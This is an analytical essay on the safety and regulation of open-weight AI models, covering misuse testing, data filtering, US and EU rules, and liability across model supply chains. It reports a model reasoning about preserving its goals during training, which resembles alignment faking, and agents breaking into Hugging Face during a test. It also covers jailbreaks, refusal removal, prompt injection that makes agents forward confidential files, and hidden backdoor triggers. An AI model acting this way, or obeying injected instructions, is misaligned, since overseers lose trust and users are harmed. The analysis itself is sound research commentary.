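A developer can fix a serious fault in a closed model for every customer overnight, but can't change or recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. If Meta deleted Muse Spark Open from its page on the Hub, for example, the weights would still be available in another format on Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*.

A developer can publish filters that screen requests and answers, but whoever runs the model can switch them off. Later training can also remove a model's own safeguards. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the Hub holds thousands of versions of advanced models that people have altered so they no longer refuse anything. Checks before release therefore matter more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, and they need to cover what the model could do without its safeguards.

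*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models and their regulation, found that safety practices differ widely between developers and between countries, and that there is no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release a model. In most places the developer decides alone, though Constantin points out that the EU's exemption for open-source AI does not cover frontier models.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

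Developers have often tested an open-weight model by counting how many harmful requests it refuses. This shows how the released version behaves, but not what a determined person could do with the weights. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers also tested versions they had trained for misuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work on the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

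OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could train gpt-oss further but could not build a model as good from scratch. They made one version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests, and others that were as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so the researchers mostly used harmless substitute tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. For one new test, scientists with PhDs wrote out procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. The researchers kept 52 of these, each with three questions about what had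 gone wrong.

The biology version beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's own tests and scored lower on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the biology version was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of a DeepSeek model that could search the web. The biology version was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures.

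Training for cybersecurity made little difference. All versions of gpt-oss scored below o3 on hacking puzzles, and without hints, no model completed any of the longer attacks on simulated networks. The released model had never refused these tasks, so the researchers had no refusals to remove. They estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical on the attacker's own machines, but would probably attract attention on someone else's network.

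Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open-weight models, and that the added risk was small. OpenAI considered this finding when deciding to release the model.

This test was much more useful than counting refusals, but it had gaps. The researchers gave the model fairly simple tools and acknowledged that better ones might raise its scores. Anyone with the weights can keep trying new tools for years, so a test in August 2025 can't establish the limit of what gpt-oss will be able to do. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio and METR gave feedback. The researchers did not give rival models the same extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

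### Inkling and Muse Spark Open

Thinking Machines took a similar approach with its Inkling models in 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says the company trained versions to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or hacking than other open-weight models already did. It doesn't mention training them to be better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI had done, so this test seems to have been easier to pass.

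The company also gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable people, including ones about self-harm. FAR.AI tried to get the model to give dangerous help with weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might scheme, sabotage work or notice that it was being tested. None of them found that Inkling added meaningfully to the risks from existing open-weight models.

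When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it said that it had given the model extra safety training, that the results showed "strong safeguards", and that the model met the thresholds in Meta's own policy. Meta published detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon", so people could download the weights before they could read it.

| | gpt-oss | Inkling | Muse Spark Open |
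|---|---|---|---|
| Tested with refusals removed? | yes | yes | the announcement doesn't say |
| Tested after training for biology or hacking? | yes | the company's post doesn't say | the announcement doesn't say |
| Outside testers | SecureBio | Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI, Apollo Research | the announcement names none |
| Published results | a paper with scores | a post with conclusions but no scores | a model card, with a full report to follow |

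The first row of the table matters a lot for Muse Spark Open because of Meta's findings on an earlier model. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* rated that closed model as high risk before mitigations and moderate or lower after them. Muse Spark Open is a version of the next model, Muse Spark 1.2. If that model was also high risk without its mitigations, the safety of the open release depends on whether those mitigations still work after other people train the model further. On release day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software for such training. The software has many good uses, and most people who adapt the model will have no interest in misusing it, but Meta can't choose who adapts it.

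Meta says it holds models to the same standards whether it publishes them, sells access to them or keeps them closed. But a safeguard may work well in one setting and poorly in another. A downloaded copy doesn't have the safeguards built into a service, for example, and Meta relied partly on those when it released the first Muse Spark, according to its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*.

Meta also wrote the thresholds in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and decides whether a model has met them. The independent board that Zuckerberg has promised could make this process more credible if it can see the unpublished results.

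### Kimi K3 and other Chinese models

Some of the public figures on Kimi K3's knowledge of biology come from Meta. When it released the much smaller Muse Glimmer in August, Meta compared it with two models of similar size and included K3 for context. These are three of the six tests in a copy of Meta's documentation, Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, with scores in percentages:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
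|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (solving problems in virology experiments) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| HPCT (knowledge needed to work with human pathogens) | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory procedures) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

K3 scored highest on all six. Even the models that fit on a good home computer did better on VCT than specialists, who averaged about 22% when its developers introduced the test in 2025. Laboratory work also takes practical skill, so these scores don't show that the models can teach a novice to do it. They also don't show what K3 could do after someone had trained it for misuse.

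Meta's checks on Glimmer itself were lighter. Meta's policy didn't strictly apply, because Glimmer is less capable than Muse Spark, but Meta assessed the model anyway. It tested Glimmer's knowledge of chemistry and biology, and inferred its ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control from those of the first Muse Spark.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 but didn't publish a detailed safety assessment until that September, with a paper in *Nature*. DeepSeek acknowledged there that further training could weaken the model's protections. The assessment was useful to people deciding whether to keep using R1, but it came too late to inform the decision to release the weights.

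Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3 mentions a security review, which Lambert lists among the licence's commercial conditions, with a threshold of $10 billion. The review appears to concern very large companies that want to use the model, so it doesn't replace testing before release.

### When every release adds only a little

OpenAI and Thinking Machines asked how much a new model would add to what people could already download, and Meta made a similar comparison for Glimmer. This question is sensible for a single release, because withholding a model does little to protect anyone if an equally dangerous one is already on the Hub.

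This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer uses it. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test of dangerous knowledge, and each of the next ten releases scores three points more than the one before. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the tenth scores 70%. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this and advised developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well. They also warned that small open-weight models could eventually reach OpenAI's High threshold.

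A fixed threshold deals with this problem only if developers agree on it and are willing to stop there. Thinking Machines says a finding that its model adds little risk is "important but not sufficient", and plans to publish conditions under which it would stop. It favours widening access in stages, starting with a service it can monitor, then letting customers fine-tune the model on the company's machines, and releasing the weights only if the evidence supports it. The company already sells the middle stage as a product called Tinker, which gives it a commercial reason to favour this approach, but it can still cut off a customer at that stage.

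Staged access also gives people time to defend themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. The company gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to the model so that they could prepare defences before the public could use it. A developer that releases open weights without this stage gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day, and defenders may need months to repair every affected system.

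### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If later training can undo a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025). They used a list of terms to find training documents that might bear on biological weapons, then removed those that a small model classified as dangerous. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

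The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did about as well on everything else. To test how easily someone could restore the knowledge, they trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training for far longer than models protected only by later safety training, which earlier attacks had often undone within a few dozen training steps.

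This is good evidence because the models differed mainly in their data. But they were small, and a larger model may work out some of what the filter removed. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone included it in a request, so a model with a search tool could look up some of what it had never learned. Filtering has to happen before pre-training, so a developer can't add it to an existing model without repeating pre-training.

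OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered out some hazardous text and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut this way, and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, possibly because a model can still learn a fact it sees half as often. gpt-oss and o4-mini are also different models, so comparing them provides much weaker evidence than comparing matched models trained with and without a filter.

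Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that their filter reduced a model's lead over random guessing on a test of dangerous knowledge by about a third, with no significant loss on ordinary tasks. Thinking Machines still calls filtering an open question in 2026. It thinks the method could work for biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific findings from particular documents. Filtering seems less promising for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

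Users also have to trust the developer's account of what it filtered, because most open-weight releases don't include the training data. Outsiders can test whether the model will provide certain information, but if it doesn't, they can't easily tell whether it never learned the information or was only trained not to reveal it.

### The American testing framework of August 2026

Governments could check a model before release if the developer gave them access. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the US government examine certain models in the 30 days before they are released. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, drawing on American media, reported that the White House told the main AI companies on 4 August how it would do this (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026).

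The framework calls for developers to submit a model for testing if it is American, closed, and among the most advanced at cyberattacks on standard tests. Developers can decline, though some people in the industry thought it would be risky to release a model without submitting it. Developers and the White House may disagree about what counts as "most advanced". Xinhua reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably qualify.

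American open-weight models are exempt from the White House's AI vetting framework, according to three unnamed people who spoke to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. The White House had not published the framework and did not plan to, so its reasons are hard to check. The most likely reason is that open models were weaker. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that these models did not yet match the best American ones, and that the administration wanted to reduce security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States fell behind China.

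*オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), a column on the Japanese technology site Cloud Watch, called the exemption for open-weight models a strange place to draw the line. That seems right if the models were exempted because they are weaker. A model too weak to reach the framework's cybersecurity threshold doesn't need an exemption, because the threshold already excludes it. The exemption matters only for open-weight models that reach the threshold, which are the ones the government would most want to test before release.

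Supporters have a better argument from competition. The framework doesn't cover Chinese models, and in August the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. Testing only American models could delay their release without keeping dangerous models off the Hub. People who share Zuckerberg's view that a balance of power makes AI safer could also object to giving the government early access to models meant for everyone. But submission is voluntary and the order allows only 30 days, so any delay would be short, and the government would learn about models before their release.

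The White House may change the rule. Xinhua reports that exempt models might face testing later if their abilities improved sharply. But someone would have to notice the improvement before release, and under this framework the developer would be best placed to do so.

### Government tests after release

Governments can test published weights without anyone's permission. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. CAISI found that the most secure of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI also built AI agents on the models and hid malicious instructions in material the agents had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's model were 12 times as likely to follow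 those instructions as agents built on the American ones.

The 94% figure probably matters less than it seems, because someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can remove its refusals anyway. The test with hidden instructions is more worrying because the victims would be honest users. For example, if a company has an agent read its email, an outsider could send a message telling the agent to forward confidential files. Meta found a similar weakness in open-weight models of Glimmer's size. In the tests that Unsloth reproduces, attacks of this kind succeeded 28.4% of the time against Glimmer, 25.6% against Google's Gemma and 40.3% against Qwen.

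CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, and its report also promoted American models, so other groups should repeat its tests. Because the weights are open, they can do this without DeepSeek's permission. But CAISI published its results eight months after DeepSeek released R1, and only companies that heard about the results could act on them.

The UK AI Security Institute tests models and has also helped to develop safeguards, including the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Neither institute can stop a developer from releasing a model, and any fault they find after release is already in every copy.

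### What the Hub checks

Hugging Face scans files uploaded to the Hub for known viruses and suspicious commands. Security companies run their own scans, and by April 2025 one of them, Protect AI, had flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Some models come in an old file format called pickle, which can run a program on the user's computer as soon as the user loads the model. Hugging Face promotes a safer format, safetensors, which stores the weights without any code.

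Scanners can miss things. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on the Hub whose malicious code the scanner had not flagged, and Hugging Face removed them within a day. Hugging Face's own defences also failed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the company.

A malware scan doesn't show how a model behaves. A model whose file contains only numbers can pass every scan and still give terrible medical advice. Testing behaviour takes much more time and money than scanning a file, and a tester has to decide what to look for.

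Developers can also "gate" a model by requiring people to log in, share their contact details and accept terms before downloading it. The developer can approve requests automatically or one at a time. If the developer finds a fault, it has a list of people to warn, but gating can't stop those people from passing on the weights.

Hugging Face can take a model down when it breaks the site's rules. In 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which its maker had trained on posts from a message board notorious for racism. Copies that people had already downloaded still worked. Thousands of other models have no safeguards, but that alone doesn't break the rules, since researchers use some of them to study safety and many other people just dislike being refused.

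### Do many eyes find the faults?

The common argument for open-source software that enough people looking will find every bug depends on people actually looking. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software, was in public code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014, even though much of the web relied on it. Weights are even harder to inspect than code, so researchers mostly have to run the model and see what it does.

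Open weights help skilled researchers. Thinking Machines argues that the field knows how shallow models' refusals are only because researchers could study open weights directly. With open weights, researchers can examine and alter a model's internal activity, which few closed developers let outsiders do. They can also repeat each other's tests on exactly the same model, whereas a closed developer might change its model between tests.

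In October 2026, for example, Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally discussed in its written reasoning, without prompting, how its actions during training would shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A model that behaves well in training only to keep its goals from changing could behave differently later.

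People looking for viruses or rude answers would probably have missed this. Apollo, one of a few organisations that specialise in this kind of work, published its findings about two months after Zhipu released the weights. Apollo tested Inkling before release because Thinking Machines had invited it, so the difference in timing had little to do with how many people could see the weights.

Most models get far less attention. The Hub has more than three million of them, and spending one working day on each would take 12,500 people a full year. Most don't deserve a day, since hardly anyone uses them, and researchers have good reason to choose famous models because more people will read the results. But even basic information about models is often missing. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards in 2024 and found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were among those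 most often left empty.

Openness lets many people examine a model, but only a few do so thoroughly, and mostly for the best-known models. This is still better than no outside access, but it is a weak reason to skip tests before release.

### Faults that nobody has to look for

Outside the EU, most of this checking is voluntary. OpenAI chose to test gpt-oss by training it for misuse, Thinking Machines chose to invite outside testers, and American companies decide whether to submit their closed models to the government. Any of them could stop if a competitor was about to release first. Malware scanning is more dependable because Hugging Face scans every upload.

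No one is clearly responsible for testing altered models. Meta tests its own weights, but someone else may compress them, merge them with another model or train them on new data, and any of these changes could accidentally weaken a safeguard. The person who made the change may be a student with no budget for safety tests. Meta has no duty to test other people's versions, and the Hub's scanner won't detect the weakened safeguard.

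Hidden behaviour is even harder to detect. A coding model that writes insecure code only when a rare phrase appears in a request could pass every standard test, because nobody running the tests would know the phrase. Researchers are working on methods to detect such triggers, but no one has to use these methods before publishing a model or building a product on it.

Even when someone finds a fault, the warning may not reach the people who need it. Software companies have public registers of known vulnerabilities, and many programs update themselves. Open-weight models have no equally established system for reporting bad behaviour, and a copy on a company's own server stays as it was when downloaded. A hospital that installed GLM-5.3 in August would have had to come across Apollo's report in October, work out whether it mattered for its patients, and decide for itself what to do.

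## Who answers for harm when many people made the system?

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned of a "problem of many hands" in computing. So many people contribute to a computer system that when it injures someone, it may be hard to find anyone who is clearly to blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies her argument to machine learning. It uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault. Dividing up the work makes both conditions harder to meet, because each contributor causes only part of the harm and may know too little about the rest of the system to have foreseen it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that it makes no sense to blame someone who could not have prevented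 an accident by acting differently.

Nissenbaum was thinking mainly of software from companies, where different teams write different parts. The people who shape an open-weight model may not share an employer, have contracts with each other, or know that the others exist.

### A hypothetical injury

This case is invented, but each step in it is ordinary:

1. A company publishes a base model with 32 billion weights under a permissive licence.
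2. A volunteer fine-tunes it on 50,000 health questions and answers, so that it answers directly and less often tells people to see a doctor.
3. Another volunteer, the converter, quantises her version to 4 bits.
4. A hosting firm sells access to the quantised version.
5. An app firm uses the hosted model in a health app.
6. A user asks the app whether he can take a painkiller with his blood thinner. The app tells him it is safe, and he ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

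| | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Company | the model sometimes missed dangerous combinations of medicines | publish test results on medical questions |
| Volunteer | people would ask her version about their health | keep the warnings in her data, and test for dangerous combinations |
| Converter | rounding can make a model less accurate | compare some answers before and after |
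| Host | the model's name and description | ask for test results before listing it |
| App firm | users would ask about medicines and act on the answers | check answers against a drug database |

An investigator puts the user's question to each version 100 times. The base model gets it wrong 5 times, the fine-tuned version 30 times and the quantised version 45 times. If each change only added errors, 5 of the quantised version's 45 errors came from the base model, 25 from fine-tuning and 15 from quantisation. The chance that fine-tuning caused the answer that injured the user is therefore 25 / 45, or 56%.

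The evidence points to the volunteer as the main cause, but that doesn't settle who should answer for the injury. She earned nothing and never offered her model to patients. The app firm added none of the 45 errors, but a drug database could have caught all of them, and only the firm knew exactly what the app was for.

The investigator can run this test because every version is a public file. With a closed model, the developer might already have replaced that version. Cooper and colleagues call tracing this kind of harm "an addressable technical challenge". *No One to Blame* (2026) is more pessimistic. It lists nine kinds of condition under which accountability for AI can't be achieved, including gaps between organisations in a supply chain. That seems too strong here. The investigator has a good idea of what went wrong, but nobody had agreed beforehand who should prevent it.

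Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court or regulator, that can demand an explanation and impose a penalty. The actor doesn't have to be the person who caused the harm, and the law can choose someone because they can explain the system or pay for the damage.

### Where developers place responsibility

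*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) is based on interviews with 27 people who worked on AI, including four university researchers, seven contributors to open-source projects and employees of eight companies. Most accepted that AI could do harm, but they nearly always thought preventing it was someone else's job.

People who worked on general methods felt furthest from any harm. One interviewee compared himself to someone who sells pipe-making equipment to a customer who then makes gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who had built translation demos from existing parts did not take full responsibility for the framework underneath, and thought the client who deployed the service had final responsibility. A technical lead at a firm making virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme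 managers dealt with the customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. Modularity lets programmers use a part without understanding how it works, and it encourages them to think of their own part as finished once they hand it over. One interviewee had no work time set aside for thinking about harm, and one team had a contractor write its first model card.

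Some people did act when they could see how others would use their work. One team left out tools that would have made it easy to turn a program that finds faces into one that identifies people. Another team disliked a job that involved tracking garment workers on 15-hour shifts, and kept putting it off until the client gave up. The study can't show how common either attitude is, because the researchers found participants partly through their own contacts and referrals. They also did the interviews before ChatGPT was released, when far fewer people outside the field were adapting language models.

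In a companion study, *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed 11 people from one project that makes software for deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. They chose the project as an extreme case. A 2019 study had found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the subject's consent.

The project's leaders opposed such uses, but they had released the software under the GPL, a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. They considered adding a filter to block pornography but decided against it because anyone could remove it, and they feared that users would move to a copy of the project with no rules. Several interviewees thought the technology would have spread without them. Another compared the project to a paint manufacturer, which nobody blames for an offensive painting.

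The leaders could still refuse to help. They banned people who asked for advice on making pornography, and users knew the rule. But one leader admitted that crash reports sometimes showed him that the software was being used for pornography, and that he tried not to look because the reports helped him improve the software.

Pressure from other companies had more effect. The leaders published their rules after Google removed the project from its search results and GitHub put it behind a login page. They also cleared old pornographic images from the project's discussions. One leader said misuse of the software wouldn't bother him much, but a viral video with the project's name attached would. The developers depend on the sites that host their work, even if an open-source licence gives them no control over users.

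### The case for clearer handovers

Dividing up work can also make duties easier to assign. When a car maker buys brakes from another firm, both know who tests what because they have agreed a specification and signed a contract. *What's my role?* (2024) proposes a similar approach for AI in safety-critical systems, in which, during development, the parties draw up a model of who is responsible for each task.

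Widder and Nafus suggest a version that could work for shared models, in which the model card would stay with the model and each person who changed the model would add what they knew. In the hypothetical, the volunteer would write that she had removed many of the warnings and had not tested for dangerous combinations of medicines, and the converter would write that he had checked only whether the file loaded. The app firm would then know that nobody had tested the answers its users depended on. If it launched the app anyway, it would clearly be at fault.

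Better model cards would help, but they rely on people knowing what to write down. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation at the end of the supply chain may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep it confidential, a supplier may not realise that it has created one, or the risk may come from combining parts that seemed safe separately. Better model cards can deal with the first. For the other two, someone has to test the finished system, and the app firm is usually the only party that has it.

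That paper would keep the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible, but would give its suppliers a share according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. By those standards, the app firm bears most of the responsibility for the hypothetical injury, and the volunteer bears some because she removed warnings from answers about health.

A car maker can also refuse to pay a supplier that skips its tests, but nobody pays the volunteer or the converter. Most derivatives on the Hub come with little documentation. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, where few people keep good records and each can plausibly blame someone else in the chain.

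### The AI Act and open models

The European Union's AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* defines as whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The Commission's guidelines treat a model that generates text as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations. Suppose the hypothetical company trained its base model on 5.5 trillion tokens, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3. Training Olmo 3 took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, about 11 times the threshold.

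Open-source models have a partial exemption:

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | yes | exempt | yes |
| Documentation for firms that build on the model | yes | exempt | yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | yes | exempt | yes |
| A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | yes | yes | yes |
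| Risk assessment, safety tests, incident reports and security | no | no | yes |

To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let people use, change and share the model without monetisation. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a law firm's guide, notes that a licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify either, because it requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement.

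The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models support research and already provide transparency. This is only partly convincing. In the hypothetical, the app firm can download the weights, but it can't learn from them which medical tests the company ran. The exemption removes the documentation that would have included this information.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Publishing information about a dangerous model doesn't make it less dangerous, and according to the Act's preamble, an open-source model may be harder to bring into compliance after its release. A provider must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The threshold is a rough measure,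 because a better training recipe can make a model stronger without more computation, as with DeepSeek V3. But the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

### When does a modifier become a provider?

Under the Commission's guidelines, people who modify a general-purpose model become providers if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. In the hypothetical, the converter did no training, and the volunteer trained on about 50 million tokens. To reach a third, she would have needed 1.8 trillion, or about 37,000 times as many. Even if she had reached it, she would have had to document only her own changes and data.

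Modifiers often don't know how much computation the original model took. In that case, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the limit is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ otherwise. If the hypothetical company had kept its figure secret, the volunteer's limit would have been about a tenth as high, though still far above the amount she used.

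The rule spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computation is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. Someone can remove a model's refusals with very little training and not count as a provider, while a university that uses a third of the original computation to teach the model Finnish would count. The guidelines are not binding, and BCLP describes the underlying question as whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a regulator could look beyond the computation in an unusual case.

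The role of provider can also pass to another firm without anyone changing the weights. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, if a developer outside the EU has clearly ruled out use of its model there, a firm that puts the model into an EU product becomes the model's provider. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, gave no rights to companies based in the EU. An app firm that overlooks such a clause could take on duties meant for the company that trained the model.

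### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict access to the EU market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can't recall downloaded weights, so its strongest sanction is a fine, which works only against a provider with money and a known address.

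Enforcement has so far mostly meant asking questions. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October critics were complaining about the pace and resources of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

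Rules for AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them, fall more heavily on the app firm. It already has to tell users that they are talking to an AI. An app that counts as a medical device may also face the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed those rules for regulated products until August 2028, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Yicai also reports a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual content without the subject's consent. The ban applies to open-source systems too, because the Act's exemption for them doesn't cover banned practices.

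The injured user can complain to the regulator, but none of the fine would go to him. To get compensation, he has to use other laws.

### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. The user would have to prove that the app was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the app firm to hand over evidence. If the technology makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or causal link that seems likely.

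The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But if a firm builds such software into a commercial product, the firm is liable for the software's defects. The law therefore assigns responsibility that the contributors never assigned themselves. The user sues the app firm, regardless of whether fine-tuning or quantisation caused the fatal error in the answer.

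| | Duties under the AI Act | Liability to the user under the new directive |
|---|---|---|
| Company | copyright policy and summary of training data | depends on whether the free release was a commercial activity |
| Volunteer | none as a model provider | none, if she did it without a commercial purpose |
| Converter | none as a model provider | none, on the same condition |
| Host | probably none just for hosting | possibly, as the supplier of a component |
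| App firm | tell users they are talking to an AI; perhaps high-risk duties from 2028 | yes, if the app was defective |

The entry for the company is the most uncertain. Courts will have to decide whether giving a model away to sell chips or cloud services counts as a commercial activity. If it does, an "as is" clause in the licence won't protect the company from liability to injured people, because the directive doesn't let manufacturers contract out of that liability.

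This arrangement gives the app firm a good reason to test its app. It may be hard on a small firm that chose a well-known model in good faith, since the firm can't recover its losses from a volunteer whom the directive excludes. It also does little for a user if the app firm has gone bankrupt.

### What courts have decided so far

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. In a Florida case that tested its scope, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let her argue that the app was a defective product and that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided either point. The models were also closed, and the mother alleged that Google had been closely involved in developing the service, so a company that only uploads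 weights would have a better defence.

Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make any of them liable without other grounds. Nissenbaum had listed blaming the computer as a separate barrier to accountability in 1996.

The main cases about open-weight models concern copyright, not injuries. In November 2025 the English High Court ruled on the picture agency Getty Images' claim against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge held that the model's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store Getty's photographs. She found limited trade mark infringement where the model had produced images with Getty's watermark, and rejected the argument that only the users who typed the requests were responsible. In California, artists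 are suing Stability along with another company that helped develop the model and two companies they accuse of building on it. In August 2024 a judge let copyright claims against all four go ahead, including a claim that Stability encouraged infringement by distributing the model.

Public authorities have tended to act against whoever is closest to the victim. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that produce fake nude pictures of real women and girls. He said the sites relied on altered open-source image models, but he did not sue the models' original developers. Regulators can also act against intermediaries. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* cites the $1 million that Lingo Telecom had to pay the US communications regulator for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Biden, though Lingo had not made the recording.

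No court appears to have held the developer of an open-weight language model liable for an injury involving someone else's version of it.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Some developers have tried to assign responsibility through the licence. BigScience released BLOOM in 2022 under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which forbids about a dozen uses. They include exploiting children, spreading falsehoods to harm people, making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, and giving medical advice. If the hypothetical company had used this licence, the app firm would have broken it by launching its app. Stable Diffusion came out about six weeks later with a similar licence.

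RAIL licences require anyone who shares a derivative of the model to pass on the same restrictions and make them binding on the next person. Derivatives include even a new model trained on the original's outputs. In the hypothetical, both the fine-tuned and the quantised versions would inherit the ban on medical advice. But if the volunteer had carelessly labelled her version "MIT", the host and the app firm might never have seen the ban.

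The Free Software Foundation argues that even a ban on using software for torture does not belong in a licence, because nobody could enforce it. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil?* (2022) also reports the foundation's objection that if some developers forbade military use and others forbade meat production, a program built from hundreds of parts would become nearly impossible to use legally.

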